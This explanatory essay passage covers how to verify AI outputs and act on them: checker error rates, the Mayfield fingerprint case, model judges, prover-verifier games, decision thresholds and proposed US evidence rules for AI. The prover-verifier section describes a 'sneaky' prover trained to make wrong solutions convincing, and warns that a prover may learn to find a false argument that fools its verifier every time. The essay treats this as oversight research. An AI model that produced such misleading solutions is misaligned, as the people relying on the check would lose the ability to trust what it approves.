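A checker that passes 10% of wrong outputs cuts the chance of error in the outputs it approves from 10% to 1.2%, while one that passes half of them cuts it only to 5.5%. The checker in the last row passes 95% of right and wrong outputs alike, so its verdict gives no information about whether an output is right, although the high approval rate may look reassuring.

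The first column must describe this source's mistakes. A checker that catches 90% of mistakes in general may catch far fewer of this source's if both have learned the same falsehoods. If the checker shares 44% of the source's mistakes and catches 90% of the rest, it will pass about half of the source's wrong outputs, which puts it in the third row. A developer who tests a checker on errors planted by people may therefore overestimate how much it helps.

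### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A database search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, a second examiner verified the identification, and a supervisor agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. An independent examiner appointed by the court also agreed with the FBI. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologized.

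The three later examiners' errors were not independent. If they had been, and each examiner had a 1% chance of confirming a false identification, all three would do so one time in a million. The Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed the case in 2006, found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, which is a risk when a computer searches the prints of millions of people for close matches. The first examiner had also reinterpreted unclear details of the crime scene print after seeing Mayfield's, and the second knew that a colleague had already made an identification.

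In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer the first conclusion from the request, so the laboratory also has to send exclusions and inconclusive comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that knowing an earlier conclusion can influence an examiner's own. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years before, but said it was the mistakenly matched pair from the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their conclusions. The sample is very small, but the result is consistent with the more frequent disagreements in Houston when managers hid the first conclusion.

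Two examiners who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if the evidence misleads them both. Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's, and blind verification would not have changed that. When other examiners rechecked false identifications from the Miami-Dade study, they did not repeat the errors. But the FBI had searched a database for similar prints, and the Miami-Dade researchers had not.

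### Models as judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. If it sees the first model's answer and reasoning, it is in much the same position as the examiner who verified the Mayfield print. Developers can make the check blind by having the judge solve the problem from scratch and then comparing the two answers. A blind check still won't catch mistakes that both models learned from the same training data.

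Many developers take a majority vote from a panel of judges. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied how far to trust a panel's verdict on a single item. Their method, SCUR, gives each verdict a risk score without using the right answers. The score rises if the panel as a whole is close to undecided, if a judge is unsure, or if a judge's confidence differs from a prediction based on the other judges. It also rises if verdicts shift when the researchers swap the order of the answers or change the grading instructions, but this information was available for only three of the five benchmarks.

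| Benchmark | Judges | Panel verdicts that were wrong | Wrong among the half with the lowest risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19% | 8% |
| LLMEval² (answers to varied prompts) | 5 | 21% | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena (user preferences) | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% | 24% |

The scores clearly help, but even the safest half of the verdicts contains many errors. Some of these errors arise because people disagree about which chatbot answer they prefer and because MMLU's answer key contains mistakes. The gain over simpler methods is modest. When Ba and colleagues ranked verdicts only by how undecided the panel's average probability was, 17.4% of the safest half were wrong on average, compared with 14.7% for SCUR.

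In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge preferred answer A, but the correct label was B. By vote count alone, this verdict would have looked as safe as any, but SCUR gave it a risk score of 0.967 out of 1 because the panel was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers on this item. Position bias can make a whole panel agree for the same bad reason, and swapping the answers exposes it. If all 17 judges confidently make the same factual error in every condition, however, SCUR can't detect it.

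### Questioning the answer

Another approach is to have the model defend its answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, then accepted the argument, rejected it, or challenged its weakest claim. If challenged, the prover had to respond. They treated an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it. They first tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

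With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 84% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 52% of the rest. The published percentages imply that the verifier accepted 128 of the 152 right answers and 24 of the 46 wrong ones. It passed about half of the prover's mistakes, like the checker in the third row of the earlier table. With GPT-5.4 as prover, GPT-5.4-mini was a much stricter verifier, accepting only two of 44 wrong answers but also only 83 of 154 right ones. Its accepted answers were right 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio for an acceptance was about 12, though two accepted errors are too few for a precise estimate.

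When Sonnet played both roles in a single call, its accepted answers were only 14 percentage points more accurate than the rest, compared with 29 points when Haiku was the verifier and had to raise at least one challenge. A model seems to be worse at attacking claims it has just made.

A checking model's approval can even be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Haiku accepted about 23% of Sonnet's right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. The answers it accepted were right 15% of the time, and the others 22%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it dimly recognized and accepted what it could not evaluate. Nobody can detect this failure without an answer key, because it shows up as a difference in accuracy, although they describe it as a warning that users can see without knowing the right answers. With two stronger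 models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were again more accurate than the others, at 59% against 31%.

Repeated sampling was a better filter than the questioning in one comparison. When eight samples from Sonnet all gave the same answer, which happened on 72% of the GPQA questions, that answer was right 91.5% of the time. But the two methods catch different errors. All eight samples agreed on 12 wrong answers, and the stricter version of the questioning, which includes a compulsory challenge, flagged eight of them. Both methods approved the answer on 54% of the questions, and 96% of those answers were right.

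In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Zhang and colleagues report that judges in experiments did better with debates than with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Hammond and Adam-Day note that one of these studies found only a limited benefit over letting the judge decide alone.

### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In a prover-verifier game, a helpful prover writes convincing solutions with right answers, a "sneaky" prover writes convincing solutions with wrong ones, and a verifier learns to tell them apart. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in 2024. Their model became easier to check but got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a difference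 they called a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, keeping the same answer. Training rewards the second model for making right answers convincing and penalizes it for making wrong ones convincing. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right on its own and 56.9% after rewriting, while a model trained in the older way got 22.3%. But these were small, old models, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

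The ideal result of this training is a verifier that no wrong solution can fool, but the verifier is another trained model and has an error rate. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between training it to make few mistakes on average and training it to do well on its worst input. A verifier with a low average error rate may still accept the same false argument every time, and a prover trained against it may learn to find that argument.

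### Outputs without a certificate

Many high-stakes outputs have no certificate, because no simple procedure can establish that they are right. Some of their parts can still be checked.

| Output | What someone can check now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | The cited cases exist and contain the quoted words | Whether the argument is sound |
| Engineering design | The calculations are right and meet the building code | Whether the assumed loads are realistic |
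| Diagnosis | The findings it cites are in the patient's record | Whether this disease caused them |
| Forecast | The data are accurate and the probabilities add up | What will happen |

An output that passes a partial check may be only slightly more likely to be right. Suppose a diagnosis is 90% likely to be right, and a program checks every finding the diagnosis cites against the patient's record. If right diagnoses never misquote the record and 30% of wrong ones do, a diagnosis that passes is 93% likely to be right. The increase is small because the program catches only misquotations, and most wrong diagnoses in this example come from misinterpreting findings that are in the record.

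A new measurement, such as MAI-DxO's targeted test for hand sanitizer poisoning, can do much more. The test can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the model learned in training. If a test is positive in 95% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't, a positive result raises the probability that a diagnosis is correct from 90% to 98.8%, the same as a checker in the second row of the earlier table. Doctors can't always get such a test. For some diseases, including Alzheimer's, a definite diagnosis has long required examining the brain after death.

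Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until after the event, and someone usually has to act on it before then. Even afterwards, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If a model estimates a 2% chance that a dam will fail this winter and the dam holds, the true risk could still have been 0.1% or 20%.

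## Is a high probability enough to act on?

Someone who receives an output without a certificate must either act on a probability or not act. The probability they need depends on what they plan to do.

In an invented example, a town has closed a bridge after a flood. A model analyses the sensor data and reports that the bridge is sound. If the engineer in charge reopens the bridge and the model is wrong, the expected damage is $99 million, allowing for the chance that the bridge holds anyway. If she keeps it closed until the next full inspection and the model is right, the town loses $1 million in detours. Write p for the probability that this output is right. Then, in millions of dollars:

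expected cost of reopening = (1 − p) × 99

expected cost of staying closed = p × 1

Reopening is cheaper when p is greater than 99 × (1 − p), which is when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed 99. The output must therefore be more than 99% likely to be right. The same reasoning gives a general rule:

act if p / (1 − p) > cost of acting wrongly / cost of wrongly failing to act

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right choice in the same situation.

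The threshold can also be low. Suppose that missing a blood clot in the lung is four times as bad as giving blood thinners to a patient who doesn't need them. The ratio is then 1/4, so a doctor should start treatment if a diagnosis of a clot is more than 20% likely to be right. If the only treatment were dangerous surgery, the same diagnosis might have to be 95% likely to be right. A developer who calls a model "accurate enough" is therefore assuming something about how people will use its outputs.

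When the threshold is high, small errors in the probability are expensive. Suppose an output has a confidence score of 99.5%, but outputs with that score are right only 97% of the time. An engineer who trusts the score will reopen the bridge at an expected cost of about $3 million, when keeping it closed would have cost less than $1 million. The damage figure is also a guess, and doubling it would raise the threshold to 99.5%.

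### Is it worth checking again?

The engineer could pay for a load test before deciding. Suppose the test passes 95% of sound bridges and 10% of unsound ones, and she thinks the model's report is 95% likely to be right. Without the test she would keep the bridge closed, at an expected cost of $950,000. With the test, she would reopen the bridge only if it passed, and things could go wrong in two ways:

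- The bridge is sound but fails the test (probability 4.75%). It stays closed and the town loses $1 million, which adds $47,500 to the expected cost.
- The bridge is unsound but passes (probability 0.5%). She reopens it, which adds 0.005 × $99 million, or $495,000.

The expected cost falls to $542,500, so the test is worth buying if its price is below $407,500. The table gives this maximum price for other starting probabilities and for a cruder test that passes half of all unsound bridges.

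| Probability that the report is right | Decision without a test | Most she should pay for the good test | Most she should pay for the crude test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Keep closed | $0 | $0 |
| 95% | Keep closed | $407,500 | $0 |
| 99% | Either | $841,500 | $445,500 |
| 99.9% | Reopen | $39,150 | $0 |
| 99.99% | Reopen | $0 | $0 |

A check is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the bridge is 80% likely to be sound, a pass on the good test raises that to only 97.4%, so she would keep it closed. At 99.99%, she would reopen it even after a failed test, because sound bridges fail the test 5% of the time and this one would still be 99.8% likely to be sound. Checks are most valuable when the probability is near the threshold for acting. The calculation leaves out delay, which can make even a free test a bad choice for a patient who needs treatment within the hour.

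Better data about the model can be worth buying for the same reason. Suppose the engineer thinks the model is right about either 99.9% or 97.9% of such bridges, with equal probability. If she has to decide today, only the average matters, and at 98.9% she keeps the bridge closed. If she could learn the correct figure from more testing, she would reopen the bridge at 99.9%, and the information would be worth $450,000 for this bridge alone.

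### Identification as a decision

The engineer can weigh the consequences because the town has given her that job, but it is less clear that a fingerprint examiner should. *A formal approach to qualifying and quantifying the ‘goodness’ of forensic identification*, by Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, applies the same rule to examiners. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left a print, declaring an identification is the best choice only if a false identification is less than 1,000 times as bad as a missed one.

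"Decision empiricism" studies how examiners perform over many tests, while the "logic of decision" concerns what one person should choose in one case. Error rates belong to decision empiricism. They help to show whether an examiner should be heard at all, and they affect the probability that the suspect is the source. But even combined with a prior probability, they cannot show that declaring an identification was the best choice in a particular case, because that also requires a judgement about how bad each mistake would be.

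The decision can't be based only on how bad each error would be, either. Under the minimax rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A false identification is worse than a missed one, so an examiner who followed this rule would never identify anyone, however strong the evidence. Biedermann and colleagues reject the rule for this purpose because it makes gathering evidence pointless.

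Their theory doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, or whose judgment of how bad each error would be. An examiner who announces an identification has implicitly supplied both, usually without hearing the rest of the evidence. Different people need the examiner's answer for different purposes, even if, as a laboratory could argue, the police need a plain one. A detective looking for a lead can reasonably investigate someone who is 10% likely to have left the print, while a jury needs a much higher probability. An examiner who reports the strength of the evidence can serve both. Similarly, if the model's output were "reopen the bridge", its developer would in effect have chosen how to weigh a collapse against a detour.

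### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Courts use thresholds too. In most American civil trials, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. The rule above gives the same threshold if wrongly making a defendant pay is as bad as wrongly rejecting a plaintiff's claim. For criminal trials, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

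Two famous puzzles suggest that a probability above the threshold may not be enough. In one, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets, and the organizers sue one spectator picked at random. He is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, which is more likely than not, yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If he did, the organizers could sue the other 999 and win every time, even against the 499 who paid.

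The other puzzle grew out of a 1945 Massachusetts case, and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe made it famous in 1971. A bus runs someone down at night. The Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town, and the victim has no other evidence about which company's bus it was. Most people would not make the company pay. Suppose instead that two companies own equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability is again 80%, but now many people would make the company pay. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells found that people gave similar probabilities in the two kinds of case but were much more willing to hold the company liable when they had a witness.

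The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the witness's evidence is causally connected to the accident. If the witness is right, she said "blue" because a blue bus drove past her, whereas the accident had no effect on the company's share of the buses. This seems to be a real difference, but the court doesn't know that the witness is right. If she misjudged the colour, no blue bus caused her testimony, so the court can be only 80% sure that the causal connection exists.

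David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the witness's evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim had been false. If a red bus had hit the victim, the witness would probably have said "red", but 80% of the town's buses would still have been blue. They think courts should value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. Evidence that depends on whether a spectator paid gives him a reason to pay. If the organizers can win against anyone in the stands, he is liable whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no such reason.

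Martin Smith's answer, which he applied to criminal convictions in 2018, relies on normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim being false would need more explanation than the claim being true. If the witness is wrong, there must be some reason, such as poor light, a bad memory or a lie. But if a red bus hit the victim, nothing needs explaining, because a fifth of the buses are red. This account fits most people's reactions well, but it has a serious drawback. Even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, a court that insisted on normic support would reject the statistic, yet it could accept a witness who is wrong one time in five.

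### Is all evidence statistical?

Defenders of statistical evidence reply that the witness's testimony is statistical too. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that evidence which seems to be about one individual rests on generalizations. On this view, a court should believe the witness only because people who see a bus in such conditions usually get its colour right. DNA evidence is a stronger example, since it persuades juries largely because a profile is rare. A coincidental match would be very unlikely but would need no special explanation, so a match seems to lack normic support, just as the market share does.

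Rejecting statistics also leads to more mistakes. Suppose 1,000 victims sue the Blue Bus Company based only on its 80% market share. If every victim wins, 200 verdicts are wrong, compared with 800 if every victim loses. But if the company had to pay every time, it would pay for the 200 accidents its rivals caused, and the rivals would pay for none, however badly they drove. This is the incentive problem again, which the error counts leave out. It doesn't depend on treating an 80% probability from a witness as higher than an 80% probability from market share.

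David Kaye, who criticized the "1 in 18" fingerprint figure, gave a different reply in 1979. He argued that when a plaintiff offers only a statistic, the court should ask why there is no better evidence. Perhaps the victim could have asked for the company's route records and chose not to. The missing evidence then lowers the probability, possibly below the threshold. This reply works for many real cases, but not for a version of the puzzle in which everyone agrees that no other evidence exists.

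The dispute matters much less for the bridge or the blood clot, where nobody is being accused. The engineer would be foolish to ignore a reliable statistic because it lacked normic support. A patient might want the doctor to look more closely at her own case, but mainly because that would improve the probability estimate. When an output leads someone to punish, accuse or reject a person, however, that person can fairly complain that the decision would have been the same whatever they had done. Isaac could make this complaint if a college turned him away because of his town's average.

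### Where AI evidence falls

A benchmark score is like the market share. Researchers measured the score before today's patient arrived, so it would have been the same whether or not today's diagnosis was right. If the model is right 83% of the time, a wrong diagnosis needs no special explanation.

But the doctor also has the diagnosis itself, which is more like the witness's testimony. The model produced it from this patient's symptoms and test results, and might have named another disease if those had been different. The score corresponds to the witness's 80% record with colours. So a doctor who acts on a diagnosis from a well-tested model isn't relying on a bare statistic. She would be if the model ignored the patient's details and always named the most common disease.

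A confidence score is sensitive if it would have been lower had this output been wrong. The AUROC gives some idea of how often scores are sensitive across many outputs, but not whether the score for this output is. A score is not sensitive if the model would repeat the same false fact in every run, or if the score is little more than a group average.

Language models also choose their words with some randomness. If a model gives the right dose with probability 98% and a wrong one with probability 2%, a wrong dose may need no explanation other than chance. By Smith's standard, the model's output then provides weaker support than a calculator's, because a calculator that shows a wrong sum must have a fault.

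A certificate gives the best support for acting on a model's answer, because a sound checker would have rejected the answer if it had been wrong. A wrong answer could pass only if the checker was faulty or the question was misstated. Thomson's causal test is harder to apply to mathematics, because numbers don't cause anything. But that test and the sensitivity test were meant for events such as accidents, and someone with a valid proof doesn't need either.

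### How American evidence law divides the question

Before a jury weighs an expert's opinion, the judge decides under Rule 702 whether to admit it. Paragraph (c) of the rule covers the reliability of the method, and paragraph (d) covers its application to the case. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) lists what judges may consider under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, its standards and controls, and whether scientists generally accept it. Most of these factors concern the method rather than the particular result before the court.

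Koehler quotes an earlier version of Rule 702(d), which required that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has required that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of them. The change directs judges to examine the opinion itself, including whether it claims more than the method can support. The committee that drafts the rules advised forensic experts, in its note on the amendment, not to claim absolute certainty when their methods are subjective.

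The amendment also wrote the standard of proof into the rule. The side offering the expert must show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not to be met. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh. The 50% threshold applies to the judge's finding that the method and its application are reliable, not to the probability that the output is right, and Rule 702 sets no maximum error rate.

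Leaving reliability to the jury is risky, because jurors underestimate error rates and also overestimate how well researchers have tested forensic methods. Koehler gave 322 Americans eligible for jury service three false statements about this testing. One was that tests over the past few decades provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods used in court. More than four in five believed each statement, and 64% believed all three.

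Koehler therefore wants judges to rely on the wider scientific community for advice about methods. Judges' main handbook is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition appeared at the end of 2025. Its guidance is not law, and parts of it are disputed. The judiciary has since removed the chapter on climate science, and the National Academy of Sciences will review how it was developed, according to Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter*.

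### The proposed rule for AI

Rule 702 covers AI when an expert witness relies on it. It does not clearly apply when a police officer runs a face recognition program and tells the jury the result, without knowing how the program works. Other rules require evidence that a computer's output is authentic, but Furman points out that an authentic output can still be unreliable.

In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Some public commenters thought the committee should wait until there was a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

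At its May 2026 meeting, the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and still distinguishes between a reliable method and a reliable application of it to the facts. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, and the draft note mentions convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate.

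Under the draft note, a judge would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether its training data represents the population involved. The judge would thus face the reference class problem directly, with no rule for deciding how similar the circumstances must be. The note further recommends checking whether independent evaluators have had access to the system and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

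If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that its method is not reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and citing validation studies that show a low error rate. A good record could then partly substitute for an explanation. This is reasonable when judging the method, but less so when judging whether it was correctly applied to the facts of a case, because no validation study can show that an officer uploaded the right photograph.

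The committee also worries that the opposing lawyer cannot cross-examine a program, so it thinks the rule against hearsay is a poor fit. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin disagrees and, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts generally exclude what a witness heard from another person, with exceptions, and he thinks the same framework would let them separate good AI evidence from bad. His proposal would stop an officer from simply repeating a chatbot's conclusion, but courts would still need error rates to know which kinds of AI statement deserve an exception.

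Rule 707 is still a draft in late 2026. Because of the revisions, the committee would have to publish it for comment again, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to hear from technical experts in the autumn on whether the rule is needed at all. At its October 15 meeting in Boston, a panel discussed deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, according to Bellin's abstract, no evidence rule "squarely prevents" an officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.
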